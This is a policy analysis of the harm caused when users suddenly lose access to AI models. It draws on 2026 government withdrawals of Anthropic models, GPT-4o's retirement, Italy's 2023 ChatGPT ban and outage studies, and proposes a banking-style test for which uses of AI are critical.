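The US Defense Department's withdrawal of Anthropic's models began as a contract dispute. The department wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026, after the company refused the department's terms, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its models, according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it* (Kahn, 2026). The Defense Department and agencies in a similar position had up to six months to phase them out.

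In early March the department declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The designation required the armed forces to stop using its models and barred defence contractors from using them on government contracts. A contractor could keep Claude for its other customers, but had to make sure nobody used it on the defence work.

Dependence was probably deeper here than in the other two cases. Anthropic said that Claude was reportedly the department's most widely used frontier model and the only one on its classified systems. A replacement on those systems needs security approval as well as the right abilities. OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for classified systems within hours of the president's order, but moving work to a new model and checking the results takes much longer than signing an agreement.

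The only financial estimate concerns the supplier. When Anthropic sued on 9 March, it said agencies were already cancelling contracts and "hundreds of millions of dollars" were at risk in the near term (Fortune, 2026). Like Legion, it was asking a court for help and had reason to stress the damage. The department has not published an account of delayed operations or extra costs, and would find it hard to do so if the work was classified.

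The government seems not to have stopped using Anthropic's models entirely. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, kept using Mythos, according to The Next Web's report on Legion. Federal agencies were also among the first organisations to regain access to Mythos 5 in June. Officials may have decided that no other model could do certain security work, or relations with Anthropic may have improved. Either way, the February order to stop using Anthropic did not mean that every agency had found a substitute by the summer.

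### The withdrawals compared

| Withdrawal | Notice | Duration | Substitute | Observed harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, June 2026 | A few hours for Anthropic, little or none for users | About 19 days | Opus 4.8 or a rival's model | Interrupted projects; one user needed about three hours to recover; no published financial loss |
| Mythos 5, June 2026 | A few hours for Anthropic, little or none for users | 14 days until the first approval, longer for others | Mythos Preview for some, otherwise weaker models | Interrupted testing at Britain's AI Security Institute |
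| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, August 2025 | None | Days for paying users, permanent for free accounts | GPT-5 | Distress and disrupted habits; no reliable measure |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, February 2026 | 15 days | Permanent | Newer GPT-5 models | Renewed distress among a small share of users |
| Anthropic products at the Defense Department, 2026 | Up to six months | Meant to be permanent, but use continued in places | OpenAI and other suppliers | Anthropic alleged cancelled contracts; no public measure of harm to the department's work |

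None of these cases combined long dependence, no warning and no good substitute. Fable 5 was withdrawn suddenly, but few people could have come to depend on it. GPT-4o had devoted users and was withdrawn just as suddenly, but its replacement could do most of the same tasks. The Defense Department probably had the hardest work to move, but it also had the most time. The modest harm recorded in these cases therefore does not show that a sudden loss would be harmless for an organisation with no alternative.

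The amount of notice users got did not depend on how much they needed. The Defense Department could take months because it disputed Anthropic's terms and the models still worked. Officials allowed only hours for Fable 5 because they thought it was dangerous. OpenAI faced no such emergency in August 2025 and could have announced GPT-4o's removal weeks ahead, as it partly did the following January.

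## What bans and outages reveal about sudden loss of access

The withdrawals of Fable 5 and GPT-4o produced many complaints but almost no measurements of lost work. Researchers have better measurements from Italy's four-week ban on ChatGPT in 2023 and from the service's outages. In each case, many people lost access at once for reasons unrelated to their work. Economists call this a natural experiment because it resembles a trial in which a researcher takes the tool away from one group and leaves it with another.

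### How the comparison works

The amount of work done in Italy might have changed even without the ban, which began a week before Good Friday, when many people were about to go on holiday. A before-and-after comparison therefore isn't enough to measure the ban's effect. The usual solution is difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a group that kept access from the change in the group that lost it.

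Suppose Italian programmers publish 100 pieces of software in the week before a ban and 70 in the week after. In France, which has no ban, the number drops from 100 to 90. Italy's total fell by 30, but it would probably have fallen by 10 without the ban, as France's did. The estimated effect of the ban is therefore a loss of 20.

The method assumes that without the ban, Italy would have followed the same trend as France. Researchers can't observe this directly, but they can check whether the two countries followed similar trends in the weeks before the ban. They can also pretend the ban happened on another date and see whether the method wrongly detects an effect.

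### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI disabled it for users there until 28 April. Three papers estimate the ban's effect on programmers from public records of when people did certain kinds of work on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

Kreitmeir and Raschky published the first estimate, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), within three weeks of the ban and later replaced it with a larger analysis, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) then covered the whole ban and the month after it.

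| | 2023 paper | 2024 paper | 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub users | About 8,200 | More than 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Countries compared with Italy | Austria and France | Austria, France and Spain | France and Portugal |
| Time covered after the ban began | Two working days, then three more | Four working days | Four weeks, plus four after access returned |
| Main measure | Whether a user released software that day | Whether a user did any productive work that day | Number of code contributions each week |
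| Less experienced users | Accounts opened since about 2016 | Accounts opened in 2017 or later | The newest quarter of accounts |

#### A short drop in software releases

The 2023 paper's main result was that releases (finished versions that other people can download) fell by about 50% in the first two working days, with no clear effect over the next three. The fall appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile.

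The large percentage drop reflects a small absolute change. On an ordinary day, about 24 in every 1,000 of these users published a release, and the ban lowered that by about 12. About 960 of the Italian users listed an organisation, so the estimate amounts to about a dozen fewer people publishing a release each day. Broader measures of activity did not change significantly.

Kreitmeir and Raschky think the programmers recovered by getting around the ban. A virtual private network (VPN) can make a user in Milan appear to be in a country where ChatGPT still worked. On the first working day of the ban, Italian searches for VPNs were 52 points higher on Google's 100-point scale than expected from searches in other EU countries. Use of Tor bridges, hard-to-block entrances to a network that hides users' locations, was about 9% higher over the week. The drop in releases may therefore reflect time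 spent restoring access.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect because the search and Tor data cover all Italian internet users and do not show what any programmer did. If programmers were back to normal on Wednesday because they had ChatGPT again, their recovery is little evidence of how well they could work without it.

#### No clear average effect, and better work by newer users

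Kreitmeir and Raschky studied more than four times as many users and found no clear average effect on the amount or quality of work, except that users closed fewer issues (reports of bugs or requests for changes). Normally, 1.4% of users closed an issue on a given day, and the ban cut that share by almost a third.

Less experienced users did better without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to do some productive work on each of the first two working days without it, and project owners accepted a larger share of their proposed changes. The statistical evidence was stronger for the improvement in quality than for the increase in activity. Experienced users were largely unaffected, though they closed fewer issues.

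The paper suggests that ChatGPT had been giving beginners faulty code that took them a long time to fix. It cites an experiment in which ChatGPT answered 52% of 517 programming questions incorrectly and readers overlooked the errors 39% of the time. The paper also accepts that ChatGPT might just have been a distraction. Current models write much better code than ChatGPT did in early 2023, so a beginner would be less likely to benefit from losing access to one today.

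The two papers are easier to reconcile than their headlines suggest. Neither found a significant change in total activity. In the first paper, the fall in releases came mainly from older accounts, and in the second, experienced users closed fewer issues. Publishing a release and closing an issue both finish a piece of work, so the ban may have delayed completion more than it reduced the work itself. The 50% figure comes from a small number of rare events in a paper that its authors have replaced, so it should not be used to predict the harm from a withdrawal.

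#### A larger loss over the full month

Bonabi and colleagues found that Italian users' combined total of new projects, code submissions and proposed changes fell by 6.4% during the ban. Users had averaged about six of these contributions a week, so the average user made roughly one fewer every two and a half weeks. Users also took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages, although this result was statistically weaker.

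The newest users' contributions fell the most, by 15.2%, and had not fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT returned. The 2024 paper found the opposite for less experienced users.

The 2024 and 2025 papers may disagree partly because they define inexperience differently. The 2024 paper counted everyone who had joined since 2017 as inexperienced, including people with six years on the site. The papers also use different measures. A beginner who made one small change on each of four days, instead of ten changes on each of two days, would look more active in the 2024 paper but less productive in the 2025 paper.

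Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days is too short to see the real effect because software projects take weeks. That cannot be the whole explanation, since their own estimates show a 7.9% fall in the first week. The falls in the second and third weeks were small and statistically unclear, and the fall in the fourth week was 7.4%, so the estimates show neither steady recovery nor steadily growing harm.

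The papers also disagree about substitutes. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Italians could still use two rival chatbots, Claude and Google's Bard. Bonabi and colleagues give later European launch dates for both and conclude that nobody could have switched to them. The dates support Bonabi and colleagues on official access, but people who used a VPN to reach ChatGPT could presumably have reached a rival the same way. Italy had banned only ChatGPT, and the papers agree that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, kept working. Much of the technology behind ChatGPT was therefore still available.

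Bonabi and colleagues checked whether VPNs had distorted their result by looking separately at the first week, when they thought few people would have had one. But the earlier search data show that interest in VPNs jumped on the first working day. If many programmers kept using ChatGPT through VPNs, the true effect of losing it was larger than 6.4%.

The averages also include people who had never used ChatGPT and so lost nothing. If one programmer in five had relied on it, for example, a 6.4% average fall would mean a 32% fall for those who did. *AI and jobs*, a review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), reports that AI raised productivity by 20–60% in controlled trials and 15–30% in field experiments, but generally by less in natural experiments. Including non-users in the averages may help explain the smaller effects. For continuity planning, this means that a small average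 fall can include a few organisations that have almost stopped working.

### Analysts and investors

Studies of finance provide more direct evidence about the people who were using the tool. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared analysts in Italy with foreign analysts who covered the same companies. During the ban, the Italian analysts issued fewer profit forecasts, and the effect was stronger for those whose earlier reports appeared to have been written with AI help. Forecasts also became less accurate, and the gap between buying and selling prices for shares widened, which makes trading more expensive.

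An earlier version of this work, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (2023), estimated that the shares of Italian companies more exposed to AI did about 9% worse than those of less exposed companies. The abstract of the 2025 version does not mention this figure. Even if the figure is right, it does not measure four weeks of lost work, because share prices also reflect investors' expectations, and investors may have feared a longer ban or stricter rules.

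Outages allow a similar comparison over minutes or hours instead of weeks. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, studied eight major ChatGPT outages between February and August 2023, lasting from 18 minutes to four hours, and found that US share trading fell significantly during them. Two articles from Singapore Management University, where Cheng, Lin and Zhao worked, differ on the size of the fall. Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market* puts it at about 10%, and Lee's *Accounting for AI in the stock market* puts it at about 6%.

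Trading did not drop until about 30 minutes into a ChatGPT outage, which suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to read and interpret news rather than to place orders. The drop was larger for companies that had just published news, and larger among professional investors than among individuals.

*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) found that individual investors also traded less during ChatGPT outages. Across 21 outages, their trading volume was 5.6% lower than at the same times of day on the five previous trading days. *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (WashU Olin, 2025) describes research in which individuals' trades began to follow AI sentiment, a model's reading of how positive information is, soon after ChatGPT's release. The link weakened whenever the service went down. Short sellers, who bet on falling prices, had followed the same signals for years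 before ChatGPT existed, so they probably had their own tools.

It is less clear that anyone was worse off. He found that prices moved less and trading became slightly cheaper during outages. He attributes this to ChatGPT giving many people similar answers, which leads them to trade in the same direction and overreact. Cheng and colleagues also observed smaller price movements, but attribute them to a lack of well-informed trading, and conclude that ChatGPT makes prices more accurate in the long run. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* supports their view with evidence that prices absorbed information more slowly during outages.

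The researchers therefore agree that people traded less but disagree about whether the missing trades would have been useful. A fall in activity shows that people were using the model, but an authority would also need evidence of serious harm to others to call that use critical. A slight drop in stock trading over two hours is not enough to show such harm.

### Students and office workers

There seems to be no comparable study of a ban or outage in education. The nearest evidence comes from experiments in which people get AI help and then lose it. In one experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 168 people answered reading questions. Those who had used AI for the earlier questions solved 76% of the last three without it, while those who had never had it solved 89%. Those who lost the AI also skipped more questions.

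That effect appeared within one session. PPC Land's *Students who use AI for homework lose 20% of their exam scores* describes a longer-term effect in school pupils. Their exam scores without AI fell only slightly in the first month after they adopted it, but the decline grew for about six months before levelling off at 20%. An exam is a planned loss of access for a few hours, and pupils are still learning skills that experienced workers already have. Still, if adults' skills weaken in a similar way, the same withdrawal would do more damage after six months of use than after one.

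Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, asked ten frequent users in South Korea, most of them students, to give up AI models for four working days and keep a diary. The participants worked more slowly, accepted lower quality in their writing and asked other people for help, which some found more useful than the AI. They also felt more ownership of what they produced. One worked overtime, and another said afterwards that they could now start on the tasks they had been putting off.

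The study had ten volunteers and no comparison group, so it cannot show how large these effects are. It probably also missed the hardest cases, since one participant would not have joined if a coding assignment had been due that week. A real withdrawal could come during such a week. The diaries do describe how people cope with a short loss of access. They often postpone work or do it less well, and a count of output might not capture either.

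### How often services fail, and whether they fail together

OpenAI's status page, where the company reports its own incidents, gives some idea of how often ChatGPT used to fail. The 21 cases in He's study are the full outages on that page that overlapped with US stock market hours in 2023 and 2024, or about one every five weeks. The market is open for less than a fifth of the week, so the total number of outages was presumably higher, but multiplying by five would be wrong because outages may be more common when more people are using the service.

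These figures are a limited guide to current risk. They depend on what OpenAI calls a full outage, and a service that is slow or fails for only some users can also stop people from working. The count ends in 2024 and covers one company, so it does not give a failure rate for today's ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

Cheng told Lee that fears that one AI tool's outage would shut down the market were "unwarranted because competing tools are available". That is reasonable when only one tool fails, but on 3 September 2026 ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping failures. A user who kept one of these services as a backup for another could have found both unavailable.

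Nobody has established a common cause for the September failures. They may have been a coincidence, although independent failures should rarely overlap. If three services were each down 1% of the time, any particular two would be down together for about 53 minutes a year, and all three for about half a minute. The services may instead have shared a supplier that failed. Oh and colleagues note that a failure at Cloudflare, a company that handles internet traffic for other firms, disrupted ChatGPT and many other services in November 2025. It is also possible that users of the first service to fail moved to the others and overloaded them.

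Each possible explanation for overlapping failures would call for a different remedy. A coincidence would need none. If the services shared a supplier, the remedy would be a backup that does not use it. If displaced users were overloading other services, a backup could fail even with separate suppliers, most likely after a very popular model was withdrawn. *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?* (LeCompte, 2026) describes a paper by Lu, Xu and Vulicevic that distinguishes outages at one provider from those affecting several, using records for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini from March 2023 to November 2025.

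### From short interruptions to long withdrawals

The longest outage in Cheng and colleagues' study lasted four hours, while the suspension of Fable 5 lasted more than a hundred times as long. Multiplying the effects of an outage does not give a sound estimate of the effects of a suspension, because people can postpone work for an afternoon but not for a month.

A hypothetical insurance office handles 100 claims in an eight-hour day with an AI model and 60 without it. When the model is working, staff can fit in ten extra claims a day. A two-hour outage leaves ten claims unfinished, and the office catches up the next day. A four-week withdrawal leaves 800, which would take another 80 working days to clear, so some customers would wait months for money to repair a roof.

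The harm can also ease over time as people adapt. During an outage, people expect the service to return and have little reason to look for an alternative. In a long withdrawal, they could move to another model, hire staff or relearn the task. The total damage keeps growing unless they make these changes faster than the backlog builds up. Outages are too short to show whether this happens. The Italian ban was long enough, but the weekly results are too uneven to settle it.

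The ban was also easier to get around than many withdrawals would be. It applied only in Italy, so users could still reach ChatGPT by using a VPN to appear to be in another country. That would not work if the developer had switched the model off for everyone. Kreitmeir and Raschky point out that many organisations in Italy did not allow VPNs on their computers. A bank or hospital that followed its own rules might therefore have had no way round the ban.

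The way people used AI in 2023 limits the evidence too. ChatGPT was about four months old when Italy banned it. A programmer typically asked it a question, read the answer and decided what to do, and could carry on more slowly without it. The half-hour delay before share trading fell also suggests that people read the model's output before acting on it. Where an AI agent now carries out a series of steps, losing the model can stop the work at once and leave it half done, and there may be nobody on hand who knows which steps the agent had finished.

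An agent may also continue with a weaker model and make mistakes, as Gene Kim's did in June 2026. The Italian studies mostly counted how much work people did, which would not reveal such mistakes.

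## Which users depend on AI models, and which uses are critical

How often people use something is a poor guide to what would happen if they lost it. A hospital may go years without using its emergency generator, but losing it would matter more than losing a coffee machine that staff use every hour. Most figures on AI count users or uses. To measure dependence, researchers would also need to know what work would stop without the model, who would suffer, and how soon the user could find a replacement.

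### Businesses and banks

Intuit, which sells accounting software with AI features, surveyed small businesses in Britain and found that 88% used AI regularly, up from 68% in October 2025, according to Business Quarter's *British SMEs overtake US AI adoption* (2026). Regular users can differ widely in how much they depend on AI. A bookkeeper who has a model sort every invoice and a café owner who asks a chatbot each week for menu ideas would both count, but only the bookkeeper would have an immediate problem if the model were withdrawn.

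The number of tools a business has is a little more informative, since a second tool might serve as a fallback. Hale (2026), in *New data claims small businesses haven't expanded their use of AI*, reports that the number rose only from 1.4 to 1.6 in three years. If 1.6 is the average among businesses with at least one tool, at least 40% of them have exactly one. Businesses with more than one aren't necessarily safer, because their tools may do different jobs or use the same model.

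*Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), a business survey by the British government's Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, covers how often firms use AI and how important it is to them separately. Importance is closer to dependence than frequency of use is, but a firm can consider a model important without depending on it. A design studio, for example, might call its model essential but be able to replace it in an afternoon because a rival's model does the job equally well.

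At financial firms, 53% of "high-materiality" systems contain third-party AI, but many of these may be able to run without it. A lending system that uses a model to summarise applications, for example, might still work without the summaries. Trading firms use more autonomous AI mainly for research, coding support, surveillance and other lower-risk tasks, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026). Losing it would slow them down, but they could probably still trade.

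### Health care and individuals

A count of doctors who use AI groups minor uses with critical ones. One doctor may use a chatbot to tidy up a letter, while another uses specialised software to look for signs of a stroke on a scan. The stroke software may have its own model and keep working even if every chatbot were withdrawn.

AI companies usually report how many people use a product each day or week. Someone who asks for one recipe and someone who talks to the model for three hours every night each count as one weekly user. A small share of users can also be strongly attached to a model, as was probably true of the 0.1% who still chose GPT-4o each day.

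### Public bodies and their American suppliers

Official inventories list tools, and their inclusion rules determine what outsiders can learn. According to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026), the British minister Ian Murray told Parliament in February 2026 that departments publish records of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions or interact with the public. Departments are still adding records. An internal tool for summarising documents might meet neither condition, even if staff no longer knew how to work without it.

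Computer Weekly reported in November 2026 that ten of eleven AI tools at the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the British government's work, rely on US companies' models. The count doesn't show how many officials use each tool or what would happen if it stopped. The Cabinet Office withheld its continuity plans, so outsiders can't tell whether officials have substitutes ready. Detailed plans could help an attacker, which may justify keeping them private, but the department could still publish how long each tool would take to replace.

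Some parts of the UK government have made it easier to replace a model. Humphrey, a set of AI tools for civil servants, uses models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The government pays for them as it uses them so that it can swap one for another, according to News Sniffer's *UK government rollout of Humphrey AI tool raises fears about reliance*, a copy of a Guardian article from June 2025. This helps if one company's model is withdrawn, but all three companies are American, and a single US order could cover them all.

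The tools may also share computers. The Next Web (2026) reports that 95% of Britain's central and local public bodies spent money on the largest cloud companies in 2023/24, or 99% including software that runs on those companies' systems. The figures cover all computing, most of it unrelated to AI, but relying on the same few companies makes it more likely that two models from different developers would fail together because they run in the same data centre.

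*The UK's defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance*, a techUK opinion article, says the US military had "no adequate substitute" in February 2026 when it faced losing an AI system used across its operations. This is a stronger claim of dependence because it concerns whether the system could be replaced, which a count of users would not show. The Defense Department's six-month phase-out is consistent with the claim, but the department's own assessment would be better evidence than an outsider's.

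### Britain's review of losing frontier models

The US order of June 2026 made this dependence a political issue in Britain. On 7 July the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee warned that the country "may not be able to count on its allies" for important technologies, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*. The committee cited US restrictions on the latest models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. It also said the government had "no coherent strategic framework" for technological sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it relies on. Information Matters' *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #4* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department cleared OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for public release on 9 July, after a twelve-day delay.

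In August the Financial Times reported that the Cabinet Office had asked the business department to assess urgently what would happen if British consumers and businesses lost access to frontier models. *A Preview of Everyone's Problem* (2026), a blog post by Lumenova AI, which sells AI governance software, summarises the article. Officials expected to finish the assessment within weeks. By early December the government did not appear to have published a result.

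The economic part of the review covers what British firms would lose if they had to wait even a few weeks for a new model that competitors abroad were already using. That is a reasonable question, but it doesn't address what would stop if firms lost a model they already relied on. A London software company that gets a new model a month after its rivals in New York may lose a contract, but its existing products still work. Whether a government finds that delays cost firms a lot or a little, it could still fail to identify critical uses, such as a hospital's daily use of a model it has no way to replace.

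The other part of the review looks at whether foreign users of the newest models could exploit flaws in British systems before anyone repaired them. Here a delay could cause serious damage even if nobody in Britain had ever used the new model, because a well-equipped attacker might easily find a flaw that had been hidden a month earlier.

Depending less on American models would also have drawbacks. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, told a committee that not having frontier technology for defence would seriously compromise security, according to a UK Parliament transcript. He thought Britain was better placed to build bargaining power in parts of the AI supply chain than to produce all of it at home.

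### Cyber defence and the Bank of England's warning

Cyber defence may be a critical use of AI models because of what attackers can do with them. In May 2026 the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA said that frontier models' cyber abilities were "already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve", and at lower cost, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models* (2026). They advised firms to plan for these risks.

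Defenders have used the same abilities on a large scale. The Bank of England reports that Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, around twenty times its normal rate. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, usually announces fewer than five software vulnerabilities a month. In May 2026 it announced 26, covering 75 issues, and AI models had found most of them. By 22 May, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to identify 23,019 possible flaws in publicly available software and had reported 1,596 to the people who maintain it.

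These counts of discoveries and repairs show that AI has greatly increased the amount of security work, but not that the work would stop without a particular model. Anthropic's numbers suggest that finding flaws may no longer be the slowest part. If the model had been withdrawn on 23 May, maintainers would still have had a long list to work through.

In the Bank's most optimistic scenario, defenders use AI well enough to stay ahead of attackers. Even then, the Bank warns, firms might come to rely on "a handful of frontier AI providers" to find and fix flaws, which could create a new concentration risk. The risk arises partly because the models work well. A bank that gets good results from a model has less reason to keep its old methods, and many banks may choose the same few providers because those have the best models.

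The Bank was describing a possible future and did not estimate how many firms already depend on these providers. Evidence from real attacks suggests that dependence could still be limited. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) describes a white paper that found that the attacks documented so far exploited weaknesses such as unpatched software, default passwords and services left open to the internet. A bank can deal with many of these without a frontier model, although a large number of new flaws makes it harder to fix them all in time.

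### Adapting the three-step test

A use of an AI model is critical if it passes an adapted version of the FSB's test for a bank's critical functions. The assessor asks what would happen to the people a user serves if the model suddenly stopped.

The impact assessment works much as it does for a bank. In the supply-side analysis, the assessor considers other models, ordinary software and people as substitutes. The assessor repeats this analysis for the loss of one model, one provider and all models. The firm-specific test becomes a user-specific one. For example, a model that drafts letters may matter more at a region's only hospital than at one of ten clinics in a city.

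These illustrative estimates are for imaginary users and assume that nobody prepared a fallback.

| Use | Harm after an hour | Harm after a day | Harm after a month | Time needed to switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding assistance at a payroll software company | Almost none | New features are late | 120 software changes behind schedule | Hours for another model from the same provider, two days for a rival's |
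| Finding and fixing security flaws at a bank | Almost none, unless an attack is under way | 12 extra flaws waiting | 240 extra flaws waiting, perhaps 12 of them serious | Two days for the same provider, six weeks for a rival |
| Drafting clinical notes at a clinic | Gaps in up to 75 patients' notes | 90 postponed appointments | 1,800 postponed appointments | Minutes to start typing, three months for another approved product |
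| Companionship or advice for one person | Usually slight, but possibly severe in a crisis | Distress for some people | Most have adapted, but some are still grieving | Minutes to open another account, but the new model may not feel like a replacement |

### Coding assistance

The payroll company maintains software that 3,000 small firms use to pay their staff. Its programmers complete 80 changes a week with AI and 50 without it, so after four weeks without it they are 120 changes behind. But only ten changes a week are urgent repairs, so they can do all of those first and postpone new features, and the firms would hardly notice.

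Switching would also be quick in most cases. Gene Kim, who lost access to Fable 5 in the middle of a personal project, later found it took almost no effort to move to a competing OpenAI product. A company would need longer to check that the new model followed its security rules, but two days is a plausible estimate for switching ordinary work.

The result is different if the software breaks on the day before payday. Suppose AI agents wrote the faulty part and no employee has ever read it. If each client has ten workers, 30,000 people are waiting for their wages. Another model might find the fault within an hour, while programmers working without AI might need four days just to understand the code. The company could reinstall last week's version, but that would not help if the fault was in the code for a new tax rule that had to take effect that day.

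"Coding assistance" is too broad a category to assess, just as the Single Resolution Board (SRB) considers "finance" too broad when a bank maps its services. It includes writing new features, which is not critical, and repairing software that thousands of people need by tomorrow, which could be. The repair work would be critical only if all suitable models disappeared or the company could not switch to another in time.

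### Finding and fixing security flaws at a bank

The imaginary bank that handles payments for 12,000 small businesses learns of 20 new flaws in its software each working day, some from its own AI searches and others from suppliers. According to the Bank of England, staff fixing a flaw have to check that it is real, judge how serious it is, find the systems and services it affects, and assign it to the right team. They then have to write a repair, test it and install it without breaking anything else.

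The bank receives 20 flaws a day and can fix 21 with AI, but only eight without it. Without AI, the backlog grows by 12 a day and reaches 240 after 20 working days. When the model returns, the bank can fix only one more flaw a day than it receives, so clearing the backlog would take another 240 working days.

Most of these flaws are minor. If one in twenty is serious, the bank receives about one serious flaw a day and has the capacity to repair eight flaws. It could manage safely by repairing the serious ones first, but only if it knows which they are. If the model did the sorting and staff now work through the list in order, about 12 serious flaws will be among the 240 still waiting after a month. The bank therefore most needs to protect its ability to sort flaws, even though repairing them takes more time.

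People can take over the sorting while there are few reports. At ten minutes per flaw, sorting 20 flaws a day takes a little over three hours. If the number of reports rose twentyfold, as Mozilla's monthly repairs did, sorting 400 flaws a day would take about 67 hours, or more than eight people working full time. A use that is easy to replace one year could become critical the next simply because better models had found more flaws.

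How long a bank can wait to repair a software flaw depends on attackers. It might safely leave a minor flaw for months, but it may have only a few days to repair a serious, publicly known one. The bank could switch to another model from the same provider within two days. If the provider disappeared, the bank might need six weeks to approve a new one, which would see its private code. At the higher number of reports, the bank would fail the substitution test unless it had approved a second provider in advance or had enough people to sort the flaws.

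If all the models that companies offer online disappeared, attackers would be in a better position than a bank because they could keep using downloaded copies of open-weight models. According to the Bank of England, these may be only four to eight months behind the best private models. A bank could run an open-weight model too, but it would first need the computers and staff.

A bank's market share still matters, because the loss of the model at one small bank might put its customers at risk but not the wider payment system. However, if 20 banks lost the same model on the same day, they would all be looking for security specialists at once, and suppliers might not be able to help everyone. A regulator therefore needs to look at the provider's customers together as well as individually.

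### Drafting clinical notes

A clinical note-taking tool listens to a consultation and drafts the written record, which the doctor then checks. In an imaginary clinic, 30 doctors each see 20 patients in an eight-hour day. Checking a draft takes two minutes and writing a note by hand takes five, so losing the tool adds three minutes to each consultation. Each doctor can then see only 17 patients a day. Across the clinic, 90 people a day have to wait for another appointment, or 1,800 over 20 working days.

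Unlike the bank, the clinic has a fallback that works immediately, because the doctors can type. Patients still receive care, but they wait longer for it. Doctors could instead see everyone by staying an hour late each day, which might be acceptable for a week but not for a whole winter. Moving to another AI product could take about three months, since the clinic would have to check its accuracy and privacy protections and connect it to the patient records.

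The first hour after the tool fails may be riskier than the rest of the day. The clinic sees about 75 patients an hour, and a doctor who expects the tool to record everything may not take notes. If it stops without a clear warning, details such as an allergy or a change of dose could be missing from the record. Once the doctors know about the failure, they can take their own notes.

At most clinics, this use would not qualify as critical, because nearby clinics could take urgent patients and most other patients could wait. It might qualify at a region's only hospital if managers had used the time saved to reduce the number of doctors. The hospital could then no longer restore its old capacity by asking people to type, and some of the postponed appointments could be for patients with cancer.

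### Companionship and advice

People who use a model for practical advice, such as how to appeal against a parking fine, can usually get the same help from another model, a website or a friend. Others have spent months talking to one model about their lives. They can open an account with a competitor in minutes, but the new model will not have their past conversations and may have a different manner. Many GPT-4o users were upset when it was withdrawn, even though GPT-5 was available immediately.

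Suppose 300,000 people regularly treat one model as a companion, and 1% of them, or 3,000 people, become seriously distressed when it is withdrawn. If they are divided evenly among 30 countries, each country has about 100 more people who need help, which is unlikely to overwhelm its health service. The FSB's method generally excludes losses that fall on a small number of people and do not spread to others, so this use would not be critical.

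The model may also have been harming some of these people, as the families suing OpenAI allege about GPT-4o. Users' distress at losing a model is real even if the model was bad for them, but it doesn't by itself show that the developer should have kept the model running.

### How a use can be critical when no single model is

The effect of losing one model can be very different from the effect of losing them all, as these illustrative results show.

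| Use | One model lost | One provider lost | All models lost | Is the use critical? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding assistance | A few hours' delay | About two days' delay | Slower work for months, with a risk to urgent repairs | Only for urgent repairs to an essential service |
| Security flaws at a bank | About two days' extra work | Dangerous within days if the bank has many reports and no second provider | Dangerous within days, and attackers keep downloaded models | Yes, when there are too many flaws for people to sort |
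| Clinical notes | Little change if the product's supplier can use another model | Doctors may have to type for three months | Doctors type until a model returns | Usually not |
| Companionship | Close to the full harm for people attached to that model | Similar, with fewer familiar alternatives | Similar, with no new AI companion available | Not under this test |

Suppose the bank approves three models from different providers, each able to sort 400 flaws a day. If it loses any one of them, it can move the work to another that afternoon, so none of the three is critical. Sorting is still critical, because the bank doesn't have eight spare specialists to do it by hand. If a government withdraws one model and the developer of another goes bankrupt, the last model becomes critical even though it hasn't changed.

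An authority that made a fixed list of critical models might protect a model that others could replace, or leave out one that became essential after its competitors had gone. A list of critical uses, with the models that can currently do each job, would be more reliable. Suppose a developer argued that its unsafe model must stay available because banks need AI for security. That argument would be weaker if the list included other models that could do the same work.

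However, alternative models only help if they are unlikely to be withdrawn at the same time. The abilities that let a model find security flaws for a bank also make it useful to attackers, so governments are most likely to restrict the models that defenders want. If officials had thought in June 2026 that several companies' models were as capable as Anthropic's, they might have restricted them all.

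Several models could also become unavailable together because of where they come from. The University of Surrey white paper says the US government has reportedly considered restricting Americans' access to Chinese open-weight models. If it asked allies to do the same, a country that used American models and kept Chinese ones in reserve could lose both through decisions by one government. Copies already running on a public body's own computers would still work, but the country's government might forbid their use.

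Companionship is not generally a critical use, but someone attached to one model may find no adequate substitute for it. Judging the harm to that person by the number of available alternatives would greatly underestimate it.

### Harms that the banking test may miss

The banking test excludes severe harm to a few people because an authority cannot save every service when a bank fails. Under this test, and even under the EU's broader definition, a person's distress would count only if it affected many others, for instance by overwhelming a crisis service.

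Some practical losses are also easy to miss. A blind person may use a model to read letters or identify medicines, and may have to wait for a relative to visit if the model stops. Only a few thousand people in a country might use a particular model this way, and losing it would have no measurable effect on the economy. But for one of them, mistaking one medicine for another could be more dangerous than a day's delay at a software company with a hundred employees.

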